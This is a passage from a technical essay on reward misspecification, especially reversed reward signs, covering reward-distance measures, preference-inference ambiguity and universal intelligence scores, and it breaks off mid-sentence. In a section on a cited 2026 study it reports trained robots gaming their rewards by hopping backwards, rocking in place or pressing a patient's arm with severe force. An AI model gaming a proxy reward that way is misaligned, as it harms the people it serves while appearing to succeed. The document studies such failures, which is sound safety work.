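The distance between a reward and its negation is 1, the largest possible. Every term in C(R) changes sign with the reward, so C(−R) = −C(R). The correlation between C(R) and C(−R) is therefore −1, which gives a distance of √(2/2) = 1. The only exception is a reward that is constant after standardization, whose correlation is undefined. Two unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71.

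More generally, negating one of the rewards reverses the sign of the correlation, so the squares of the two distances add up to 1:

distance(R, reference)² + distance(−R, reference)² = 1.

If a reward is at a distance of 0.6 from the reference, its negation is at 0.8. At 0.71 the two are equally far away, so a distance near 0.71 does not distinguish a reward from its negation.

The cart task shows the difference from a sign-blind measure. To keep the calculation short, we treat the cart's four behaviours as four actions in a single-state task, all equally likely in the comparison. Standardizing then just subtracts the mean. The returns are listed in the order left-green, right-green, left-red, right-red.

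| Reward | Returns | Variance | EPIC distance from intended reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 5, 2, 0, −1 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway sign reversed | 5, 0, 0, −3 | 8.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Button signs reversed | −5, 0, 0, 3 | 8.25 | 0.99 | 6 |
| All signs reversed | −5, −2, 0, 1 | 5.25 | 1 | 6 |

Unlike the variance, the EPIC distance separates the harmless mistake in the hallway from the disastrous one at the buttons.

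### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent acts optimally for reward B, its regret under reward A is at most

16 × K × (size of A) × (EPIC distance between A and B) / (1 − γ).

K describes how well the transitions used for the comparison cover what the agents do. It is large if an optimal agent takes some transition far more often than that transition appears in the comparison. If the comparison weights all transitions equally, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 with 100 states and four actions. The guarantee is then very loose, and is mainly useful for showing that the regret goes to 0 as the distance does.

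Skalse and colleagues object that this bound measures regret relative to the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same, for instance because the large values belong to transitions that never happen. They prefer normalized regret, which is relative to the range of returns, and prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on it. EPIC gives no lower bound either, since two rewards can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have an EPIC distance above 0.

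When a comparison includes impossible transitions, the distance between two rewards can be small despite a complete sign error. In a grid of 100 cells where an agent moves one cell at a time in four directions, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but at most 400 of them, or 1%, can occur. If two rewards have random values, agree on all the impossible transitions, and are exact opposites on the possible ones, they rank policies in opposite orders. But if the comparison weights all 40,000 combinations equally, their correlation is about 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the EPIC distance is only 0.1.

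Skalse and colleagues' alternative, STARC (short for standardised reward comparison), is a family of distances with three steps:

1. Remove everything that can't affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, apart from scale. This includes shaping and, unlike in EPIC, any shifting of reward between an action's possible next states.
2. Divide the reward by its size, unless it is 0 everywhere.
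3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to replace the reward for each transition with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V(s) is the value of state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Impossible transitions then have no effect. In the grid example, the two standardized rewards are exact opposites, each with size 1, so their Euclidean distance is 2, the maximum.

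Every STARC distance bounds worst-case regret above and below. If a second policy's return under reward B is at least as high as the first's, then switching to the second loses at most a constant times the distance in return under reward A, measured as a share of A's range of returns. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues summarize this as the distance being small if and only if optimizing either reward leads to similar outcomes. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds is within constant factors of a STARC distance.

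In practice, STARC improves moderately on EPIC. Skalse and colleagues generated random tasks with 32 states and four actions, and compared the distances with actual regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. DARD, a 2022 variant of EPIC that accounts for which transitions are likely, reached 0.782. STARC reached 0.856 with the same way of measuring size and distance, and 0.873 with sums of absolute values. These choices can matter more than the method, since one combination with EPIC's first step had a correlation of only 0.052.

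They also ran the only direct test of a reversed reward among these experiments, using a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The estimated STARC distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a version with random shaping, 1.26 for one with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but the exact values for the shaped and negated versions are 0 and 2. Noise in the estimates probably explains both errors, because it weakens any relationship between two rewards and so moves their distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. A team could still recognize a reversed reward from such estimates, but could not detect a small error.

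STARC's dependence on the environment also has a drawback. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would still be informative if a reward were used in a new environment. In one of their grids, two rewards lead to the same best route past a cliff when moves are reliable, but to very different behaviour when moves can go wrong. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27. A STARC distance calculated only for the reliable grid might not reflect this difference in behaviour.

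### When most transitions are missing

Teams often have to calculate these distances from recorded runs, which contain only a fraction of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the usual estimate of EPIC then sums the observed rewards but divides by the number a complete sample would contain, so the averages are wrong and the shaping no longer cancels.

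They demonstrate this with eight states and 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. A correct procedure should turn all of them into the same value for a given transition. With complete data, the standard deviation of EPIC's values was 0. The unshaped reward was only 1, but the standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the states that actually follow one another in the data. This alone would leave some shaping behind, so the formula includes four more averages that cancel it. They prove an upper limit on the remaining error that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes the gaps are in unusual pairings of states and the data contain nearly all the transitions that ordinary behaviour produces.

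In tests on a 20-by-20 grid, two versions of one reward differed only by shaping, so the correct distance between them was 0. SRRD got close to 0 with much less data than the other distance measures. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data never covered more than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did barely better than a correlation with no correction for shaping.

They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of runs, by comparing rewards inferred from its behaviour. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. The gains were usually a few percentage points. These tests didn't include a negated reward, but SRRD ends with the same correlation formula as EPIC, and all its averages change sign with the reward, so a reward and its negation are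 again at a distance of 1 if both cover the same recorded transitions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues don't use STARC as a baseline because it needs the values of states under some policy. In a large environment, that means training a network to estimate them, which partly defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without training anything. SRRD doesn't need such a network, but it corrects only for shaping.

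### Finding a reference

All these distances require a reference reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes them as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains the true rewards. Researchers testing a learning method often have the true rewards because they invented the task, but a company training a model to be helpful does not. If it had them in a usable form, it could train on them.

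The distance also can't detect a bug that reverses both the reward and the reference, because negating both leaves their correlation and therefore the distance unchanged. When two rewards differ in direction, a sign-sensitive distance detects the difference but doesn't show which reward is wrong.

Even a reference with the right sign can be a poor guide. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on the trained robot's results. On two collections of tasks, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between each system's best rewards and the ones supplied with the tasks. The averages were between about 0.2 and 0.45, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards. The written rewards therefore broadly agreed with the supplied ones, and by the rule of squares their negations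 would have been at a distance of about 0.9 or more from the supplied rewards.

Beyond that, the distance was of little use. Its rank correlation with the trained robots' benchmark scores was −0.08 on one collection and 0.08 on the other, so rewards closer to the reference did not reliably give better results. This does not contradict the mathematical guarantees, which apply to agents that optimize a reward perfectly. These robots had limited training, and a reward can be close to the reference but hard to learn from.

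The supplied rewards also had faults. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A new reward at a distance of 0 from these references would have the same faults.

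But a reference reward that is too crude to train on can be good enough to check a sign. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If a reward is 0.3 from the reference, and the reference is 0.3 from what people want, the reward is at most 0.6 from what people want, and its negation is at least 0.8 away.

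Ziegler and colleagues had a crude reference of this kind in 2019. For an earlier experiment, they had trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate how positive a text is. It was a poor substitute for human judgement, since labellers preferred the model trained on human choices over the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time. But the classifier and the labellers presumably agreed more often than not about which of two ordinary continuations was happier. With 400 continuations, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, so the sign of even a 0.3 correlation between the classifier's scores and the reward would have been clear. The comparison would have had to use the number that reached the training algorithm, after all the code that could change its sign, because the reward model's own scores might have looked normal.

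## Description length, inferred preferences and universal intelligence

A team with no trusted reference reward might try to choose between candidate rewards by simplicity. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and its most general mathematical form measures simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the description length of a string of bits as the length of the shortest program that computes it. The description length of a reward R, written K(R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs R's value for every situation and action.

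### The cost of a minus sign

A programmer can turn any program for R into a program for −R by adding one instruction that negates the output. The same instruction turns a program for −R into one for R. If it takes up c bits, then

|K(R) − K(−R)| ≤ c.

A reward R and its negation have nearly the same description length, because the two lengths differ by at most a constant c that doesn't depend on the reward. If c is 8 bits and the shortest program for R has a million bits, the lengths differ by less than 0.001%.

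The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* therefore fixes one language. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this number can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for one chosen reward and every other reward needs a thousand pages of code.

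Even a small constant matters when people turn description lengths into probabilities. The usual rule gives each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. One of the robot arm's rewards in the Reacher task subtracts the distance to the target. In ordinary code this is "−distance", and the reversed reward, "distance", is one character shorter. At 8 bits per character, the rule would make the reversed reward 256 times as likely as the correct one. In a language with a built-in word for closeness, the correct reward could be shorter.

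Evidence usually overcomes such a preference. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the language changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. But if a reward and its negation predict exactly the same observations, odds of 256 to 1 between them stay at 256 to 1 however much data a team collects.

### Explaining the same behaviour twice

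This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. For example, a company might record people driving and try to work out what they want from a journey. People make mistakes, so the company also needs an account of how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this account a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and outputs a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer can't help.

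Suppose somebody steers the cart left and presses green. Perhaps the person chooses the highest return and the reward is R, under which this run earns 5, more than any other. Or perhaps the person chooses the *lowest* return and the reward is −R, under which it earns −5, less than any other. In general, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p does with its negation. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

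Every explanation therefore has a counterpart with the opposite reward and the same predictions. Moving the person to a new environment doesn't distinguish the two, because they make the same predictions there too.

Behaviour alone doesn't even narrow the choice to R and −R, because any policy is compatible with any reward if the planner outputs that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems in optimization, and relate it to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

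Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that acting cautiously does little to limit the damage when an assistant can't tell what a person wants. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The half arises because a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the width of the range of returns, so at least one of them is half the width or more. The cart's returns span 6 points. Going right and pressing green has a regret of 3 points under both rewards, while every other behaviour has a regret of at least 5 under one of them.

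### Simplicity and the double negation

Researchers usually escape no-free-lunch results by assuming that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this fails here, because some useless explanations are among the simplest. They give three:

- The person follows π regardless of the reward, and the reward is always 0.
- The person maximizes the immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.
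- The person minimizes the immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.

These three explanations are simple because each can be produced by adding a few instructions to the shortest program for any compatible pair. The added instructions apply the pair's planner to its reward, which gives π, and then build the explanation from π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these constructions, and the negation of both planner and reward, each add at most c bits. In such a language, each of the three explanations is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most c bits.

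Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If running time counts as well as length, the three explanations are still near the minimum, though the proof for two of them assumes that the planner can read the reward's source code. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, fails because at least one part is trivial in each of the three. Requiring the two parts to have similar complexity would exclude all three but not (−p, −R), since negation adds only a few bits to each part.

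Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. It would have to separate goals from mistakes in every situation, and human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

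This evidence shows that a reasonable explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals in a biased way, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain the true planner and the true reward. The true pair would be about as short as any, and the three useless explanations would be slightly longer. The conjecture is therefore much less secure than the theorems. The result about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture, because if (p, R) is the shortest pair, (−p, −R) is still only a few bits longer.

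A team that infers a reward separates it from the planner and gives it to a machine to maximize. If both the planner and the reward were negated, the machine gets only the negated reward and pursues the opposite of what the person wants. A sceptic could object that this argument proves too much, since a physicist could also write a law of nature with two minus signs that cancel, and nobody thinks that this refutes Occam's razor. But the physicist uses the whole theory, so the signs cancel in every prediction.

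Uncertainty about the sign doesn't necessarily make such a machine cautious. If it gives probability q to R and 1 − q to −R, the reward it expects is

qR − (1 − q)R = (2q − 1)R.

At q = 0.5, this is 0 everywhere, so all policies look equally good. At any higher value, a machine that maximizes expected return follows R as fully as if it were certain of R, and at any lower value it follows −R. If the programming language makes the pair with −R 8 bits shorter, q is about 0.4% and the cart goes right and presses red. A constant that hardly affects the description length can thus determine whether the machine follows R or −R.

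### Assumptions that fix the sign

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

The most common one is noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often. In the maximum-entropy version, β measures how reliably a person does this, and behaviour depends only on the product βR. The pairs (β, R) and (−β, −R) therefore predict the same behaviour, and requiring β to be positive rules out the second. In their 2022 paper on identifiability, Skalse and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of such a policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and moving reward between an action's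 possible next states. This result rules out negation only because the model assumes that people seek reward.

With this assumption, a model can still infer the wrong sign for part of a reward. Suppose a man wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening. A noisily rational person would be unlikely to make the same mistake so often, so the model infers that he wants to smoke. The inferred reward would have the right sign for his meals, work and friends but the wrong sign for smoking, and an assistant with this reward would bring him cigarettes.

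More detailed models of the planner are meant to avoid such errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe models that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with a person's preferences. Another project starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of an agent with systematic faults. These approaches make weaker assumptions than exact noisy rationality does, but they still assume that the planner is of a known kind or close to a reasonable one.

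How a person reaches a decision could also help distinguish a reward from its negation. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two rewards are exact negations of each other. The call fits either one, but her calculation shows which she has. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, she wanted the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that her chance was below one half and called for that reason, she wanted him to win.

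This works only if an observer knows which part of the calculation represents the chance of winning, and a brain has no labelled variables. In an exchange with Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a function for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

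Settling the sign in one environment may not settle it in another. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability, and doing nothing earns 0. A reward of 3 for red and −1 for blue makes each pull worth 1 on average, and so does a reward of −1 for red and 3 for blue, so a person behaves the same way with either reward. If an engineer rewires the lever so that it always turns on the red light, a pull is worth 3 under one reward and −1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the transition probabilities change for every action, the ambiguity about next states is enough to make any policy look optimal.

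They recommend combining data sources that are ambiguous in different ways, such as comparisons of runs and demonstrations from several environments. They also warn that a source may seem less ambiguous only because the model used to interpret it is less realistic. Noisy rationality, for example, determines the sign of the reward by assuming away the possibility that makes the sign uncertain.

Later work adds assumptions or tries to tolerate the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour rewards with few nonzero entries or low rank when written as a matrix. Negation changes neither property, so the model of behaviour has to distinguish a reward from its negation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies robustness to the remaining ambiguity. Robustness works best when the remaining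 candidates roughly agree. If they include both R and −R, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the range.

### Intelligence as an average over tasks

Description length also has a central role in a well-known definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed about 70 informal definitions and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence*, is

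Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, including its reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in it. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Simple environments count most, because each extra bit of description halves the weight. An agent in this setting sees its rewards as they arrive and can learn from them.

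The score depends heavily on the programming language. A 100-bit difference in description length is small for a complicated environment, but it changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as an agent deviates from a chosen policy. With suitable languages of this kind, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that normally has the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum.

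Legg and Hutter originally kept rewards between 0 and 1, so no agent could have a negative score. Leike and Hutter observe that getting a very low score is as hard as getting a very high one, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a minimizer into a maximizer. An agent must therefore be very good at avoiding reward to score near the minimum, while an agent that acts at random usually scores somewhere in between.

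*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a practical test in which random behaviour scores zero. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a tiny language, used each program as an environment, and averaged an agent's total rewards. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are negated, so an agent that acts at random gains as much from one setting as it loses from the other. Legg and Veness ran each program with both settings, which also reduced noise in their estimates because good luck in one run tended to offset bad luck in the other.

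### Dual agents and dual environments

Alexander and Hutter turned this device into a theory. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and define a dual for every agent and every environment. An agent's dual does what the original would do if every reward it had seen had the opposite sign. An environment's dual responds to the agent's actions in the same way but gives the opposite rewards. The score counts only environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. This condition is needed because a sum of positive and negative rewards can swing back and forth without ever settling.

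For example, suppose an agent presses either a green or a red button at each step of a two-step task. Green gives a reward of 0.5 and red gives −0.5. A simple learner presses green first, then repeats its choice if the reward was positive and switches if it was negative. Its dual also presses green first, but switches after a positive reward and repeats after a negative one.

| Agent | Total in the task | Total in the dual task | Sum |
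|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner's dual | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always green | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The learner's total doesn't simply change sign in the dual task, because the learner notices the different rewards and adapts. The total does change sign if the agent and the task are *both* replaced by their duals. The dual agent in the dual task presses the same buttons as the original agent in the original task, and every reward has the opposite sign. Alexander and Hutter prove this for all agents and environments:

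V(dual of π, dual of μ) = −V(π, μ).

The sum column in the table gives the tasks equal weight. But in an ordinary programming language, an environment and its dual can have slightly different description lengths, and so different weights. If the original task had twice the weight of its dual, an agent that always pressed green would get a positive score without learning anything.

To make the weights equal, Alexander and Hutter modify the language so that every program must start with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, a program runs as before. After NEG, the computer negates the rewards in the history before passing it to the program, and then negates the rewards the program outputs. Changing the keyword turns a program for any environment into a program of the same length for its dual, so the two environments have equal description lengths. The method works for any universal language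 in which no valid program is the beginning of another, provided the language also meets a technical condition on how it encodes histories. Alexander and Hutter offer this symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about which properties a good reference language should have.

The proof that dual agents have opposite scores then takes three steps:

1. By definition, the dual agent's score is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(dual of π, μ) over all environments μ.
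2. By the rule for duals, V(dual of π, μ) = −V(π, dual of μ). The two environments have the same description length, so K(dual of μ) can replace K(μ).
3. As μ runs through all the environments, so does its dual. The sum is therefore −Υ(π).

Description length here gives each environment and its dual the same weight, so negating the rewards doesn't change the weights. It can still change the score, which multiplies those weights by the rewards the agent earns.

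An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. Such an agent can still score very well in any single task. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for every deterministic agent and environment, another agent that ignores everything it sees can earn the same total by repeating the first agent's moves. Under a symmetric language, an equal loss in the dual environment cancels each of these successes. This also limits the trick with a biased language, since a policy that ignores rewards always scores halfway between the highest and lowest possible scores.

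The theorem also applies when an engineer connects an agent's reward signal backwards, because the agent then behaves like its dual. An agent with a score of 0.3 would score −0.3, so the more capable the agent is, the more it loses on average. An agent that ignores rewards loses nothing. The score doesn't measure whether anyone wanted the rewards, because a high score means the agent is good at earning whatever rewards its environment gives.

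### Taking the absolute value

Some people would object to calling an agent unintelligent if it is extremely good at earning punishments. In response, Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value |Υ| instead. They compare the agent to a person who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test. With 20 questions, the chance of doing that by guessing is about one in a million, the same as the chance of getting every answer right. The person must know the answers, and presumably meant to get them wrong. Alexander and Hutter quote Socrates making a similar point in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, that a wise person can lie consistently, while an ignorant person who tries to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident.

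The absolute value also fits the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a measure of ability shouldn't give an agent a lower score merely because it seeks punishment. In practice, anyone who knows that an agent's score is −0.3 can reverse its reward signal and get an agent with a score of 0.3, so the original agent already had the ability, as with a reversed grader.

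One measure of goal-directedness also gives a reward and its negation the same score. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function, which plays the role of a reward, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, as does one that moves away from it 80% of the time. They reason that both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidents. They mention a signed version, in which doing worse than random gives a negative score, but use the unsigned one for simplicity.

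Negating the utility function never changes this score for a given policy, but optimal policies for a task and its negation can have very different scores. If we treat the combination lock as a single choice among 1,024 sequences, an agent that always enters the code scores 6.9 nats. An agent that always avoids the code scores 0.001 nats, because almost any behaviour avoids it. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the scores of optimal policies likewise fell as the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal area.

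The case for keeping the sign is that Legg and Hutter set out to measure how well an agent achieves the goals its environments define. An agent that consistently minimizes reward does badly by that standard, whatever its aim. Keeping the sign also lets scores be averaged. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) constructs mixtures of agents whose expected reward in every environment is the weighted average of their members' expected rewards, so a mixture's intelligence is the weighted average of its members' intelligence. This isn't true of absolute values. An equal mixture of an agent that scores 0.4 and its dual, which scores −0.4, has a score of 0, although both members have an absolute value of 0.4.

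Taking the absolute value makes sense only for the total, after luck has cancelled out across environments. If it were taken in each environment before adding up, the learner would get 1 point in the two-step task and the agent that always presses green would get 2, so an agent that learns nothing would beat one that learns.

Taking the absolute value also makes the measure only slightly less dependent on the agent's goals. It gives credit for one alternative goal, the exact opposite of the given reward, but the orthogonality thesis allows for countless others. An agent that ignored its rewards and covered the world in tulips with superhuman skill would score 0 with or without the absolute value.

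Alexander and Hutter consider both versions valid. Υ measures performance, and |Υ| measures how consistently an agent pushes reward to one extreme, high or low. Somebody deciding whether to connect an agent to a real reward needs the signed score, because agents with scores of 0.3 and −0.3 would behave very differently.

### When the sign cannot be computed

Reversing the reward signal of an agent with a negative score requires knowing that the score is negative. Alexander and Hutter show that for some symmetric languages, no program can determine this for every agent, even if the program is allowed to fail when the score is exactly 0.

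Their proof uses an environment that first gives the agent a reward of 0.01. The agent can then type in a computer program. If it does, it loses 0.51 and the environment runs the program, then gives a reward of 1 if the program ever stops. An agent that types in a program therefore gets a total of 0.50 if the program stops and −0.50 if it runs forever. They choose a language in which this environment and its dual have nearly all the weight.

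Now consider an agent that types in a particular program if its first reward is 0.01, and does nothing if it is −0.01. In the original environment, it gets 0.50 if the program stops and −0.50 if it doesn't. In the dual, it gets −0.01. These add up to 0.49 or −0.51, so the sign of the agent's score shows whether the program stops. No general method can determine whether a program stops (the halting problem), so none can compute the sign for every such agent.

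The result applies to languages built for the purpose, and Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable for any symmetric language. Without symmetry, a language can give so much weight to an environment where every agent gets 1 point that all scores are positive. The sign is then easy to compute but doesn't distinguish between agents.

The proof also doesn't rule out finding the sign for a particular agent. A test like the one by Legg and Veness estimates the score from a sample of environments, and with enough environments the sign is usually clear unless the score is close to 0. The test involves running the agent and counting the rewards it earns, unlike a calculation from the agent's code.

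## When ignoring the sign misleads an analysis of specification risk

Running an agent shows the sign of its reward only if somebody records a signed quantity. The table below lists the main measures covered so far, whether each is sign-blind, and what it is good for. No published source seems to make this comparison.

| Measure | Sign-blind? | Route to sign-blindness | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
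| States, actions, horizon, diameter, covering length | yes | leaves the reward out | planning exploration, choosing varied test tasks |
| Data needed for reward-free exploration | yes | leaves the reward out | reusing data after a reward changes |
| Worst-case sample complexity and regret | yes, if the class contains both rewards at the same scale | worst case over a class | guarantees for algorithms |
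| Sum of reciprocal gaps | no | – | estimating how hard it is to tell good actions from bad |
| Bad-policy density, effective horizon | no | – | estimating how hard one particular reward is |
| 50% time horizon | no | – | estimating how large a job a model can complete |
| Policy information capacity (PIC) | yes | symmetric function | testing whether the policy affects the return |
| Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) | only in pass-or-fail tasks | symmetric function | predicting the scores of trained algorithms |
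| Reward variance, including p(1 − p) | yes | symmetric function | predicting training speed, choosing problems |
| Pass rate, ranking accuracy | no | – | checking direction |
| Youden index J | no, but its absolute value is | symmetric function | predicting whether a grader improves a model |
| KL divergence of best-of-n sampling | yes, if there are no ties | symmetric function | tracking how far a model has moved |
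| EPIC and STARC distances | no | – | comparing a reward with a trusted one |
| Description length | almost | symmetric up to a constant | weighing hypotheses that make different predictions |
| Universal intelligence score | no, but its absolute value is | symmetric function | estimating general ability |

### A model of expected harm

Whether a missing sign matters depends on the decision. Suppose an optimizer reaches the outcome its reward favours with probability s. Failing is worth 0, the intended outcome is worth 1, and the opposite outcome is worth −L. The reward has the wrong sign with probability e. Then

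expected value = s × [(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−L)] = s(1 − e − eL).

The part in brackets doesn't contain s. If it is positive, a better optimizer raises the expected value, and if it is negative, a better optimizer lowers it. Making a reward easier to optimize therefore helps only if

e < 1/(1 + L).

| L | Highest acceptable e | Value if e = 1% and s = 0.4 | Value if e = 1% and s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
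| 1 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | −3.6 | −7.2 |

The team needs odds better than L to 1 that the sign is right. Odds of 99 to 1 are more than enough when L = 1 but far too low when L = 1,000. Sign-blind measurements don't change these odds. But if a person compares two runs of the cart and prefers the one with the higher coded return, that one answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 20, raises the odds to roughly 2,000 to 1, which is enough to change the decision when L = 1,000.

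Difficulty is evidence about s but not about L. It is evidence about e only if the team also knows how often sign errors occur in easy and hard projects.

The model also assumes that both directions are equally easy, which the combination lock shows can be badly wrong. If t is the chance of success when the sign is wrong, the expected value becomes s(1 − e) − teL, which is positive only if e is below s/(s + tL). Suppose L = 1,000 and the optimizer reaches an easy outcome 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time. A sign-blind measure has the same value whichever outcome is intended, but the project is worthwhile with e as high as 47% if the intended outcome is the easy one, and only with e below about one in 900,000 if it is the hard one.

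### Uses where the sign does no harm

When researchers compare algorithms on a fixed reward, e and L are the same for all of them, so only s matters. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, made a comparison of this kind. They proved that the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ gains exactly

λ × [KL(π₀‖π) + KL(π‖π₀)]

in reward, where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The formula holds for any reward, including a reversed one. With a reversed reward, the algorithm closest to the limit would do the most damage, but it would still be the best optimizer.

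Planning computing time is similar. Once a team has settled on a reward, reward variance helps it estimate how long training will take and choose which problems to train on. An estimate that ignores the sign can be far off, as it is for the negated lock, but the mistake only wastes computing time.

Someone deciding how securely to contain an agent may want to know what it could achieve under any goal. For that purpose, the absolute value of a universal intelligence score can be more useful than the score itself.

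### Uses where it misleads

In the model, a small s limits the damage from a mistake in the reward, but only until somebody builds a better optimizer. With e = 1% and L = 1,000, raising s from 1% to 90% lowers the expected value from −0.09 to −8.1, with no change to the reward. A team that counts on the reward being too hard to optimize for a mistake to matter may have no safety margin even at the start, because the opposite of a hard task can be easy, as with the lock.

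A sign-blind quantity can sometimes limit harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that plan with a slightly inaccurate model of their environment. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured by total variation (the most that any event's probability can be off), and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's effective planning horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one policy's return can't be more than δh² above another's in the model and more than δh² below it in reality. For δ = 0.001, this limit is 1% of the maximum return when h = 10 (0.1 out of 10) and 10% when h = 100 (10 out of 100). The limit is the same for a reward r and its reversal, 1 − r. A short horizon therefore limits the harm from errors in the world model, but not from a reward with the wrong sign.

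Another mistake is to treat variance or mutual information as a measure of a reward's quality. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, separates the two ideas for a simple training method in which a policy learns to imitate its own successful runs. He defines the action-influence in a state as

(standard deviation of the success probability across actions / its mean)².

If the team defines success by an imperfect proxy, the policy's one-step improvement in true success, as a multiple of what it would have been with the true definition, is

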